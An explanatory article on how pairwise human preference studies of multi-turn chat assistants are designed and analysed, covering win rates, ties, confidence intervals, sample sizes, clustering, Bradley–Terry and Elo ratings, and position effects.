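# Pairwise Human Preference Studies of Multi-Turn Chat Assistants: Reading Win Rates, Turn Depth and Raters' Explanations

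## What a side-by-side study of chat assistants measures

A pairwise preference study tests which of two chat assistants people would rather use. People hold or read conversations with both, usually side by side and with the names hidden, and say which is better. Researchers run such studies to compare systems they are building, while companies and public bodies run them as permanent websites that rank many systems by popular vote. These studies rely on human judgement because conversation has no single correct reply. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) gives the example of a speaker who asks what the other is doing tonight. The possible good answers share few words, so a researcher learns little from a program that checks replies against a reference answer.

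*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compares two language models within a single chat. In each session, a paid online worker gets two sentences describing a person to play and opens the chat with "Hi!". Two replies appear in random order, one from each model, without the models' names. The worker picks the reply they would prefer in a long conversation and types an explanation. The chosen reply becomes the partner's line in the chat, and the worker writes the next message. This repeats until each side has spoken six times.

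The assistant is the chat system under test, usually one language model with fixed settings. The rater is the person who compares two assistants, whether or not that person held the conversation. A turn is one user message and the reply or replies to it. A written reason is a rater's free-text explanation of a choice. A tie is a verdict for neither side. Some studies forbid ties, and others offer more than one kind. For example, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a service with buttons for "both good" and "both bad".

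The win rate is the share of comparisons that an assistant wins, and interpreting it requires knowing how the researcher counted ties. If an assistant wins 45 comparisons out of 100, loses 25 and ties 30, its win rate is 45% when ties count as losses, 60% when each tie counts as half a win, and 64% when ties are excluded. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) counts each tie as half a win in HUMAINE, a study of 28 assistants with 23,404 participants paid by the research recruitment company Prolific. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes from a French government website, excludes ties.

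*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties made up roughly 30–40% of votes in three datasets from the public voting site Arena. It also found that a tie is poor evidence of equal ability. Ties were about 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, as graded by a language model, while how far apart the two assistants ranked made almost no difference. Leaving ties out of a win rate therefore gives somewhat more weight to harder and more debatable questions. The question raters are asked affects the tie rate even more. In HUMAINE, raters declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner and 65% when comparing the assistants on trust, ethics and safety.

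### Choices that change what the number means

Raters in a per-turn comparison choose between two replies after every message, while raters in a whole-conversation comparison give one verdict on two complete conversations. Li and colleagues introduced Acute-Eval, a whole-conversation method, because most pairwise tests of the time looked at a single reply, and raters cannot tell from a single reply that an assistant repeats itself. Their raters read two finished conversations side by side, with the assistants' lines in colour and the human lines in grey, and had to pick one of the two assistants. The method caught on quickly, and *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) used it as the main evaluation.

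An invented conversation shows how far a rater's verdicts on single turns can diverge from the verdict on the whole conversation. A rater wants four dinners for a family in which one child cannot eat nuts. Each message goes to assistants A and B, each assistant continues from its own earlier replies, and the rater chooses between them after every turn and again at the end. A starts with a full menu, while B asks how long the rater has to cook, and the rater picks A. The rater then says half an hour. A adds short recipes, B offers its first menu, without recipes, and the rater picks A again. When the rater asks for something different for Tuesday, A suggests noodles in a cashew sauce and B suggests an omelette. The rater overlooks the cashews and picks A because the noodles sound better. Then the rater asks for a shopping list, sees cashews on A's, and picks B both for that turn and for the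 whole conversation.

A wins three of the four turns, a per-turn win rate of 75%. But the rater chooses B on the whole conversation, because a menu that could put the child in hospital outweighs three pleasant replies, so A's whole-conversation win rate is zero. Both figures accurately describe the rater's choices. The first turn also shows a known weakness of judging replies one at a time. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a post about how developers train and test assistants, points out that people who see only one reply favor an immediate solution over a clarifying question, because the question's benefit comes later.

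An analyst also has to decide how to add up the per-turn choices. Smith and colleagues computed both the share of turns an assistant won and a winner-takes-all rate, the share of conversations in which it won more turns than its rival. In one of their comparisons, which used the preference question and left out the opening turn, the same choices gave a win rate of 82% by share of turns and 93% by winner-takes-all. In the dinner example, winner-takes-all would count the whole conversation as a win for A, which moves the result further from the rater's final verdict.

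The results also depend on whose earlier replies the assistants continue from. With own history, as in the dinner example, each assistant continues from its own. With shared history, both continue from the same conversation, which includes some of the other assistant's replies. Smith and colleagues' per-turn sessions work this way, since the winning reply stays in the chat. If the dinner conversation had used shared history, the cashew noodles would have become part of it at turn three, and B would have had to write a shopping list for a dish it never proposed. Shared history allows a clean comparison of the next reply but gives a poor picture of how an assistant copes with the consequences of its own earlier replies, because its rival wrote some of the conversation.

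Giving each assistant its own conversation history also has a drawback. Petrova and colleagues argue that two fully separate conversations can diverge too much to compare fairly, because people follow up differently on a brief factual answer than on a long tutorial. HUMAINE therefore sends each message to both assistants at once, which keeps the user's half of the two conversations identical. But the rater then has to write messages that suit two different replies, and a good follow-up to one reply may not fit the other.

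Acute-Eval raters never talk to the assistants. The method is cheap because researchers can compare a new assistant's conversations with ones saved from older studies. Smith and colleagues caution that people may find it harder to judge conversations they didn't take part in. Experiments that test the same assistants in several formats give some idea of how much this matters.

The topic and length of a conversation determine which abilities raters can judge. Smith and colleagues assigned a persona and fixed the length at six turns. HUMAINE participants picked their own subject and had to continue for at least three turns; the median was six. Arena users write what they like and vote when they like. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes and found that about 86% came from single-turn conversations. A ranking built from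 such votes is mostly a ranking of first replies, even though the site permits long conversations. A long Arena chat can also contain several short comparisons, because the site keeps the same two assistants only until the user votes and then draws new ones, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Arena's *FAQ* warns that earlier context may not carry over to the next pair.

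The French service compar:IA combines several of these options. Users can react to single messages, vote on the whole conversation, or do both, and the site's ranking draws on both kinds of feedback (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). When a conversation held several clear choices, *What Wins a Vote?* counted only the last as a contest.

| Study or service | Verdict on | History | Rater | Topic | Ties | Length |
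|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, per-turn format | Each turn | Shared | Converses | Assigned persona | No | Six turns |
| Acute-Eval (Li and colleagues) | Whole conversation | Own | Only reads | Set by the saved chats | No | Set by the saved chats |
| HUMAINE (Petrova and colleagues) | Whole conversation | Own, with identical user messages | Converses | Rater's choice | Yes | Three turns or more |
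| SEAL Showdown (Scale AI) | Single replies, at intervals | Shared | Converses | Rater's choice | Both good, both bad | Free |
| Arena (Chen and colleagues; Arena) | Conversation up to the vote | Same pair until the vote | Converses | Rater's choice | Tie, both bad (2023–24) | Free |
| compar:IA (Termignon and colleagues) | Messages, whole conversation or both | Same pair | Converses | Rater's choice | Yes | Free |

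### Why raters compare instead of giving marks

Asking raters to compare two replies side by side avoids a problem with having them mark each assistant from one to five, which is that people use scales differently. One rater may give a three where another would give a four, and *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) notes that even one person's use of a scale can change from one day to the next. A rater who looks at two replies together doesn't need a private standard for what a four means. Marks do carry more information per answer, and anyone can turn two marks into a comparison by checking which is higher.

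*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested the two methods on seven tasks, none involving conversation, with 100 online workers per task. In the clearest case, some workers estimated distances between cities in numbers, and others only said which of two distances was longer. The numerical estimates, once converted into comparisons, were wrong 46% of the time, against 17% for direct comparisons. The median time was also shorter for comparing, at 84 seconds instead of 305. Comparing produced less error, or less disagreement where no right answer existed, in all seven tasks, although the difference was small for judging advertising taglines (29% against 31%). Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two items by first scoring each one in their heads. They also stress that each choice yields only one bit of information, so comparing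 is the better method only where it reduces the noise enough to make up for that.

Studies of chat assistants have also found that ratings shift over time. Smith and colleagues found that the scores raters gave to single assistants depended heavily on the day of collection, and they had to test all four of their assistants at the same time to get usable results. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024 for pairs of assistants whose versions never changed. Among voters who did not know which assistants they were judging, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among returning voters, so newcomers cannot account for all of the increase. The stronger assistant's share of the clear choices fell during the first months of the data, when votes were few, but did not change in 2024, so there is good evidence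 that relative choices were stable only for the later period.

Petrova and colleagues trace the theory behind pairwise comparison to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. His law of comparative judgement (1927) assumes that every item has a hidden quality and that a person perceives the difference between two qualities with some random error. With enough choices between pairs, a researcher can estimate each item's position on a scale. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model in 1952, in which each competitor has a strength and the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths. Most public rankings of assistants now use the Bradley-Terry model or one derived from it.

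### What a win rate leaves out

The Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on the differences between assistants' strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Scale AI sets Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000 and places the other assistants around it. Win rates are also relative, because they depend on the opponent. An assistant that wins 70% of the time against a weak rival may lose most of its contests against a strong one, so win rates against different rivals are not comparable without further assumptions.

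An assistant can win most of its comparisons without being good. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which compared ratings with pairwise choices for judging computer-generated gestures, therefore recommends ratings to researchers who need to measure absolute quality. By Chen and colleagues' estimate, a typical assistant on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet users rejected both replies about as often at the end of that period (20.6% of votes) as at the start (19.4%), which win rates could not have shown.

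Raters' preferences are also only loosely related to correctness. In Scale AI's data, an assistant won 20% of comparisons when its reply was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than its rival's, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Length alone clearly predicts much of the outcome, though this does not prove that raters rewarded padding, since some of the longer replies were no doubt more useful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE but thirteenth on HELM, a collection of standardised tests. The two rankings measure different things, so a buyer who needs accurate answers would be unwise to rely on HUMAINE alone.

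The largest omission is probably whether the replies help the people who asked for them. Raters judge the replies within minutes of reading them, before they have used them. The median HUMAINE session took about fifteen minutes, and the most common subject was health and medicine, at 12.9% of conversations. In that time, people who ask about a symptom can tell which reply is clearer and which they prefer, but rarely which would leave them healthier.

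## How much a win rate from few ratings can show

An assistant that wins 24 of 38 comparisons has a win rate of 63%, but this is weak evidence that it is the better assistant. If every rater chose at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time. Samples this small are common when researchers break results down by turn. Smith and colleagues collected an average of 231 per-turn ratings for each pair of assistants and each question, which leaves about 38 for each of the six turns.

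### The interval around a win rate

Suppose assistant A has a true win rate p, the share of comparisons it would win if the study ran forever with the same kind of raters and conversations. Over n independent ratings, each a win with probability p, the observed rate p̂ varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), called the standard error. When n is large, p̂ falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time.

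A 95% confidence interval turns this around. It is a range from a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The textbook formula puts the observed rate in place of the unknown p:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 24 wins in 38, the standard error is 7.8 percentage points and the interval runs from 47.8% to 78.5%.

This formula is unreliable in small samples. It takes the standard error from the observed rate, so an assistant that wins all ten of its comparisons gets an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly shows no uncertainty. Wins also come in whole numbers, so the interval's coverage (how often it contains the true rate) jumps around as the sample grows. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the textbook interval covers a true rate of 50% in 95.1% of samples with 17 observations, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9%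 with 40.

Textbook 95% intervals can miss the true value too often even at sample sizes that many researchers would consider safe. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true values. With 100 observations, the textbook interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, also contained it too rarely in small samples.

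The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It keeps every value of p that the observed rate does not contradict, using the standard error that would hold if that value were true. If the true rate were 47.3%, for instance, 38 ratings would have a standard error of 8.1 points, and 63% would lie exactly 1.96 standard errors above it. So 47.3% is the lower end of the interval. Solving for both ends gives

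(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 24 wins in 38, this is (0.682 ± 0.161)/1.101, or about 47% to 77%. The data are compatible with A being slightly worse than its rival and with A winning three comparisons out of four.

Agresti and Coull (2001) note in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion: Comment* that the midpoint of the Wilson interval is the win rate after adding about four imaginary ratings, half of them wins and half losses. These added ratings pull the estimate towards 50%, but their effect shrinks as real ratings accumulate.

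The choice of formula can change what a study reports. With one more win, 25 of 38, the textbook interval starts at 50.7% and the Wilson interval at 49.9%, so only the textbook interval would let a researcher announce a winner. When two assistants are evenly matched and a study has 38 ratings, the textbook interval wrongly excludes 50% in 7.3% of studies and the Wilson interval in 3.4%.

Two other kinds of interval are common. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation, and its coverage never falls below 95%. This makes it wider, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". A Bayesian interval comes from using the data to update a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst thought plausible beforehand. If the analyst thought all win rates equally plausible, the updated distribution is a beta distribution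 with parameters 1 + wins and 1 + losses.

| Method, for 24 wins in 38 | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Textbook | 47.8% to 78.5% |
| Wilson | 47.3% to 76.6% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 46.0% to 78.2% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 47.2% to 76.7% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 47.3% to 77.1% |

The Jeffreys prior in the last row puts slightly more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer, and Agresti and Coull prefer Wilson for practical work.

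Most readers want to know how likely it is that A's true win rate is above 50%. The Bayesian version gives that probability, which is 94.6% with the uniform prior. A confidence interval does not, because its 95% describes how the procedure performs over many studies. But the probability depends on the prior. Someone who knew the two assistants were successive versions of the same model would have expected a rate near 50%, and should find 24 wins less convincing.

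All five intervals are around 30 points wide, so getting more ratings matters much more than choosing the best formula.

### How many ratings a difference needs

The power of a study is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size. For a test of whether the true win rate differs from 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of ratings for 80% power is approximately

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

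Halving the gap between the true win rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed to detect it. Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% power takes about 195 ratings, and detecting 55% takes about 780. With 38 ratings, a study reaches 80% power only if the better assistant's true win rate is at least about 72%.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. With 38 ratings, the Wilson interval excludes 50% only when one assistant wins at least 26 of them, or 68%. An assistant with a true win rate of 60% does this about 19% of the time, and the study then overstates its win rate by at least eight points. A reader who sees only the significant results from many small studies would badly overestimate the differences between assistants.

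Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied similar arithmetic to pairs of assistants on Arena with at least 200 votes, not counting ties. The median pair was 32 points away from an even split, a difference that about 26 votes would detect with 90% power. But 17.6% of the pairs were within 10 points of even. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 260 votes, and the number rises steeply as the split gets closer to even. Lee also proved that when raters' preferences are spread evenly over many kinds of question, no scheme for choosing which questions to rate does much better than sampling them in proportion. In that case, researchers have to collect more ratings or settle for detecting larger differences.

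Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 ratings to estimate the difference, then using that estimate to set the size of the main study. In the worked example, a pilot of 50 ratings gives a win rate of 56% and a target of 731 ratings.

But the pilot's interval runs from 42% to 69%, so it hardly narrows down the number of ratings the main study needs. It is safer to decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets up the calculation this way.

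An interval that includes 50% does not show that two assistants are equally good. To show that they are, a researcher has to choose a range that counts as equal, say 45% to 55%, and collect enough ratings for the whole interval to fit inside it. This would take about 380 ratings even if the observed rate were exactly 50%.

### Ratings from the same conversation or rater

All of these numbers are valid only if the ratings are independent. Six choices from one conversation rarely are, because they share a rater, a topic and often an early misunderstanding. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it by ρ, the correlation between two ratings from the same cluster. ρ is 0 when the ratings are unrelated and 1 when they are always identical.

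With m ratings in each conversation, clustering multiplies the variance of the win rate by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With six ratings per conversation and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the effective sample is half the number of ratings. Suppose A wins 132 of 228 ratings, or 58%, across 38 six-turn conversations. If the ratings are treated as independent, the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 64% and A appears to be ahead. With the effective sample of 114, the interval runs from 49% to 67%, which includes 50%.

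Longer conversations do little to make a win rate more precise. If ratings within a conversation have a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, a six-turn conversation is worth three independent ratings, a twelve-turn conversation is worth 3.75, and no conversation is worth more than five. A researcher who wants more precision should therefore recruit more people before asking each person for more turns.

Smith and colleagues allowed each worker only one conversation per pair of assistants and question, so the ratings at each turn came from different people. But when they estimated how much paid time each format needs to reach significance, they pooled turns two to six and used a test that assumes the ratings are independent. If the correlation ρ between ratings from the same conversation were 0.2, the per-turn format would need about 1.8 times as many ratings as that test implies.

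The true ρ varies widely between settings. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a ρ of about 0.74 for language models' scores on maths problems built from the same template, and about 0.04 for their scores on programming tasks from the same software project. Drawing 100 maths problems from 10 templates rather than 100 templates made the standard deviation of the score 3.5 times as large. The simple design effect predicted 2.8 times, while a version that accounted for the limited supply of templates came very close to the observed increase. These values of ρ describe test problems rather than raters, so they don't carry over to chat studies, where researchers need to estimate ρ from their own data.

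One remedy is to resample whole clusters, which here are conversations. The analyst draws 38 conversations at random from the 38 in the study, allowing repeats and keeping all six ratings of each, and computes the win rate. The analyst repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the win rates as the interval. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models on research proposals, compared this method with resampling single comparisons. Its data had six comparisons for each of 200 research contexts, and resampling whole contexts made the intervals 11–27% wider. The order of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 repetitions.

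The analyst has to choose which ratings to cluster together. On a public website, one person can cast many votes in separate conversations, so *CoArena* (2026), which describes a voting site for AI agents, clusters by judge. Clustering by task would change nothing there, because each task appears only once. *What Wins a Vote?* resamples single votes and acknowledges that this doesn't account for repeat users, so its intervals may be too narrow. In Acute-Eval studies that show one saved conversation to several raters, ratings can share a rater, a conversation or both.

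Formulas can also give clustered standard errors, by adding up how far the ratings in each cluster deviate together from the average. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times as large as the unclustered one on a reading test with several questions per passage. Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters. In Qiu's maths data, intervals from resampling templates covered the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. A study with thousands of votes from ten raters would have the same weakness.

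A mixed model describes the clustering explicitly. It predicts the log-odds of a win for A (the logarithm of the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss) from an overall preference plus a random deviation for each rater and each conversation. This handles overlapping clusters and unequal numbers of ratings. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian model of this general kind was the only method with accurate coverage for small clustered samples, though it had an advantage because it assumed the same structure that had generated the data.

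The overall preference estimated by a mixed model describes a typical rater, not the average over raters. For example, if a typical rater picks A 73% of the time and raters' log-odds of picking A vary with a standard deviation of 1, A's win rate across all raters is about 70%.

### Testing every turn

A researcher who reports a separate win rate for each of six turns has six chances of a false alarm. If the assistants are equally good and the six tests are independent, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes 50% is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. With three questions at each turn, there are 18 intervals and the chance rises to 60%. The chance also depends on the interval formula: for six turns with 38 ratings each, it is about 37% with textbook intervals and 19% with Wilson intervals. Positive correlation between turns lowers these figures somewhat.

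The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% risk by the number of tests. With 38 ratings at each of six turns, an assistant then needs 28 wins at a turn, instead of 26, for a significant result. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences, because it relaxes the threshold after each significant result. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) applies Holm's method to a set of twelve tests.

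*What Wins a Vote?* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. This is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of any false finding, but it is sensible for a search through many possible effects. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes corrections for multiple tests and clustered standard errors.

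None of these corrections shows whether the win rate changed between two turns. The data can show a change even when the intervals for the two turns overlap, so the common practice of checking for overlap is too strict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Arena's ranking as treating assistants with overlapping intervals as indistinguishable. Suppose A wins 50 of 100 ratings at turn one and 65 of 100 at turn six, from different raters. The Wilson intervals are 40% to 60% and 55% to 74%, which overlap. Yet the difference of 15 points has a standard error of 6.9 points, and its interval runs from about 1 to 29 points, which excludes zero. Checking for overlap in effect adds the two standard errors, but the standard error of a difference between independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is always smaller.

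A significant result at one turn and a non-significant result at another do not show that the win rate changed between them. With 38 ratings per turn, 24 wins give an interval that includes 50% and 26 wins give one that excludes it, but a difference of two wins is too small to show a change.

When the same conversations supply both turns, the analyst should compare the turns within each conversation. A rater who generally favors A does so at both turns, so that preference cancels out of the difference. If ratings at the two turns have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of the difference is about 11% smaller than it would be if they were uncorrelated. The same correlation makes a win rate pooled across turns less precise. The within-conversation comparison can only use conversations that reached both turns, and those may differ from the ones that ended early.

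A single trend test is usually better than comparing turns in pairs for checking whether A gains on its rival as the conversation goes on. The analyst fits a logistic regression, in which the log-odds of a win rise or fall steadily with the turn number, and tests whether the slope is zero. Suppose A's true win rate climbs by three points a turn, from 50% to 65%, with 100 independent ratings at each turn. A trend test detects the climb about 73% of the time, compared with about 58% for a comparison of the first and last turns. The trend test uses all six turns, and it needs no correction for multiple tests if the researcher planned it before looking at the data. It still needs standard errors that allow for clustering, and it can mislead when the change is not gradual, for example when only the opening greeting differs.

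Partial pooling gives better estimates for individual turns. It moves each turn's win rate towards the overall rate, and moves it further when the turn has few ratings or when turns seem to differ little. Suppose the overall rate is 60%, one turn has a win rate of 76% from 38 ratings, and true rates vary between turns with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best estimate for that turn is then about 65%, since most of its apparent lead is probably noise. This estimate depends on the standard deviation, which an analyst can estimate only roughly from six turns. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues use partial pooling for groups of people instead of turns, estimating an overall strength for each assistant and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group.

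### What ties do to the number

Suppose A wins 40 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 30. The three ways of counting ties change both the win rate and its interval.

| Treatment of ties | Win rate | 95% interval | Rate for an even match with 30% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as losses | 40% | 31% to 50% | 35% |
| Dropped | 57% | 45% to 68% | 50% |
| Count as half a win | 55% | 47% to 63% | 50% |

Counting ties as losses can badly mislead a reader who compares the result with 50%. The interval in the first row ends at 49.8%, so A would seem significantly worse than its rival, even though A won more comparisons than it lost. The sensible benchmark in that row is 35%, the rate each assistant would have if they split the 70 decisive comparisons equally.

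The other two treatments give different win rates, but in both cases A's lead is about 1.2 standard errors, which is not significant. The half-win interval is narrower because a tie, scored midway between a win and a loss, adds less variance than either. Entering 55 wins out of 100 into the Wilson formula ignores this and gives an interval of 45% to 64%, which is too wide.

Ties also increase the number of comparisons a study needs. If 30% of comparisons end in a tie, collecting 780 decisive ratings takes about 1,115 comparisons. At the 65% tie rate that HUMAINE found for trust, ethics and safety, it takes about 2,230.

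### Strengths, ties and Elo-style ratings

The Bradley–Terry model gives each assistant i a positive strength θᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

The odds of a win are therefore the ratio of the two strengths. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A's odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance of winning, even if raters never compared the two. This is how a ranking can cover pairs with few or no direct comparisons. The model assumes that preferences are consistent in this way, so it cannot represent a case where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

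The estimated strengths are the values that make the observed results most probable. *RankJudge* (2026) finds them by repeatedly adjusting each strength until the predicted number of wins matches the actual number. *What Wins a Vote?* gets the same kind of estimate from a logistic regression in which each comparison is one row, with +1 for one assistant, −1 for the other and 0 for all others. With only two assistants, the model gives no information beyond the win rate.

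The basic model doesn't allow ties. Roger Davidson's 1970 extension adds them as a third outcome. A win for either assistant has a weight equal to that assistant's strength, θᵢ or θⱼ, and a tie has weight ν√(θᵢθⱼ). The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three, so a larger ν makes ties more likely. With 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, the estimated ratio of strengths is 4 to 3 and ν is about 0.87.

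Davidson's model makes ties most likely between equal assistants. With a ν of 0.87, equal assistants tie 30% of the time, and assistants whose strengths differ by a factor of ten tie 20% of the time. Tang and colleagues found that the gap in rank made almost no difference to how often assistants tied on Arena. This fits poorly with the model for widely separated assistants, but matters less for close pairs, where the model also predicts little change. HUMAINE uses a Bayesian version of Davidson's model.

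Public rankings usually convert strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points multiply the odds of a win by ten. The chance that the higher-rated assistant wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A gap of 10 points means a win chance of about 51.4%. Gaps this small often separate neighbors in a ranking, and few users would notice the difference.

| Rating gap | Chance of a win | Direct comparisons for 80% power |
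|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | about 9,500 |
| 35 | 55% | about 780 |
| 70 | 60% | about 195 |
| 100 | 64% | about 100 |
| 200 | 76% | about 27 |

The last column assumes independent ratings without ties. On this scale, 24 wins in 38 correspond to a lead of 94 points, with an interval from 19 points behind to 206 points ahead. If the ranking counts a tie as half a win, the percentages are average scores, not chances of an outright win.

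The interval around a single rating also depends on where the analyst fixes the scale. If one assistant's rating is set to exactly 1,000, that rating has no uncertainty, and the other assistants' intervals describe their distance from it. To find out whether two assistants differ, an analyst should calculate the interval for the difference between their ratings, which accounts for the fact that both ratings depend partly on the same opponents.

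## Which side a reply appears on, and whether raters can tell the assistants apart

A confidence interval covers only the error that comes from having a limited number of ratings. It leaves out anything that pushes every rating in the same direction, such as the position effect. This is a preference for the reply on one side of the screen, or the one that comes first, regardless of its content. If assistant A always appears on the left and some raters prefer the left, A's win rate will be too high however many ratings the researcher collects.

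### What randomising the sides does

Let p be A's win rate when position plays no part. Being on the left adds δ percentage points to it, and being on the right subtracts δ. If A appears on the left in a share s of comparisons, its expected win rate is

s(p + δ) + (1 − s)(p − δ) = p + δ(2s − 1)

With δ = 5 and s = 0.6, the win rate is 5 × 0.2 = 1 point too high. Few studies are large enough for this to matter, because near an even split it takes 2,500 ratings to bring the standard error down to 1 point. But if A is on the left every time, the win rate is the full 5 points too high, and collecting more ratings doesn't reduce that bias.

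If a coin toss assigns the sides before each comparison, s will usually be close to one half and is as likely to be above it as below. The remaining error then has a typical size of δ/√n, where n is the number of ratings, so it shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error. The table gives values in percentage points, assuming a 5-point position effect and two evenly matched assistants.

| Ratings | Standard error of the win rate | Error if A is always on the left | Typical error with coin tosses |
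|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 8.1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 228 | 3.3 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 |

The ordinary interval formulas already include this leftover error. If a separate coin toss decides the sides for each of n independent ratings, every rating has the same overall chance p of being a win for A, so the variance of A's win rate is p(1 − p)/n whatever the size of δ.

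### Coin tosses, balanced blocks and a side term

Assigning sides by coin toss often gives an uneven split in a small study. With 38 comparisons, about 26% of studies would put A on the same side at least 23 times. The researcher can prevent this with balanced blocks, for example by taking the comparisons in groups of four and putting A on the left in a random two of each four. The sides then stay nearly even whenever the study stops. If the researcher plans to report each turn separately, the blocks should balance the sides at each turn too.

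Showing each assistant equally often on each side lowers the variance of the win rate from p(1 − p)/n to (p(1 − p) − δ²)/n, where δ is how far an assistant's win rate on either side differs from its average, p. For evenly matched assistants, this reduces the variance by 1% when δ is 5 points and by 16% when δ is 20. Assigning sides in balanced blocks takes no extra effort, so a small study should do it, but a reader has little reason to distrust a study that assigned sides by coin toss.

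The analyst can also correct for position by fitting a logistic regression in which the log-odds of a win for A are β + γx, where x is 1 when A is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. β is then A's advantage without the position effect, and γ is the position effect. A rougher correction is to average A's win rates on the left and on the right. Suppose A wins 24 of 38 comparisons: 16 of the 23 in which it was on the left (70%) and 8 of the 15 in which it was on the right (53%). The average of the two rates is 61%, compared with a raw win rate of 63%. Half the difference between the left and right rates, 8 points, estimates δ, but its standard error is also 8 points, so we learn almost nothing about the position effect from this study.

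The side term is a poor choice for samples this small. If coin tosses assign the sides and the side effect is 5 points, estimating the term loses slightly more precision than it gains until a study has about 100 ratings. The regression also has no finite answer if A wins every comparison on one side. The term is more useful for large services, where abandoned chats and excluded votes can unbalance the sides after assignment. Scale AI includes a side term in its Showdown rankings, along with a term for the assistant the user was already talking to.

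### New sides every turn, or the same sides throughout

Researchers studying conversations also have to decide how often to reassign the sides. Smith and colleagues randomised the order of the two replies at every turn. If the sides stay fixed throughout a conversation, a rater can learn that "the left one" is good and keep choosing it, an influence psychologists call carry-over.

Carry-over from the first turn can give an assistant a lead in later turns even when its later replies are no better. Suppose A writes the better opening and wins the first turn 65% of the time, but the two assistants are equally good after that. A fifth of raters keep choosing the side they chose first, and the rest split evenly. If each assistant stays on the same side, A wins 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 50% = 53% of comparisons at each later turn. If the sides are randomly reassigned every turn, the raters who stick to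 one side pick A only half the time, so A's win rate is 50%, which matches the assistants' equal quality.

Keeping each assistant on the same side throughout a conversation also means that sides are randomized once per conversation instead of once per turn, so position effects average out less well. In 38 conversations of six turns each, a 5-point position effect leaves a typical error of 0.8 points in the pooled win rate if sides are randomized once per conversation, and 0.3 points if they are randomized every turn. Carry-over between turns also increases the clustering of ratings within a conversation.

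Reassigning sides every turn is therefore better for judging which assistant writes the better next reply. This is easy with shared history, because only one conversation is on the screen. With own history, fixed sides are close to unavoidable, because a rater could hardly follow two conversations that kept changing places. Fixed sides also suit a whole-conversation verdict, which is supposed to include the user's early impression of an assistant.

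Smith and colleagues compared five methods, but none was a per-turn method with fixed sides, so their data cannot show how strong carry-over is. A researcher could measure it by keeping the assistants on the same sides throughout half the conversations and reassigning sides each turn in the other half, then comparing how often raters stay with the assistant they chose first.

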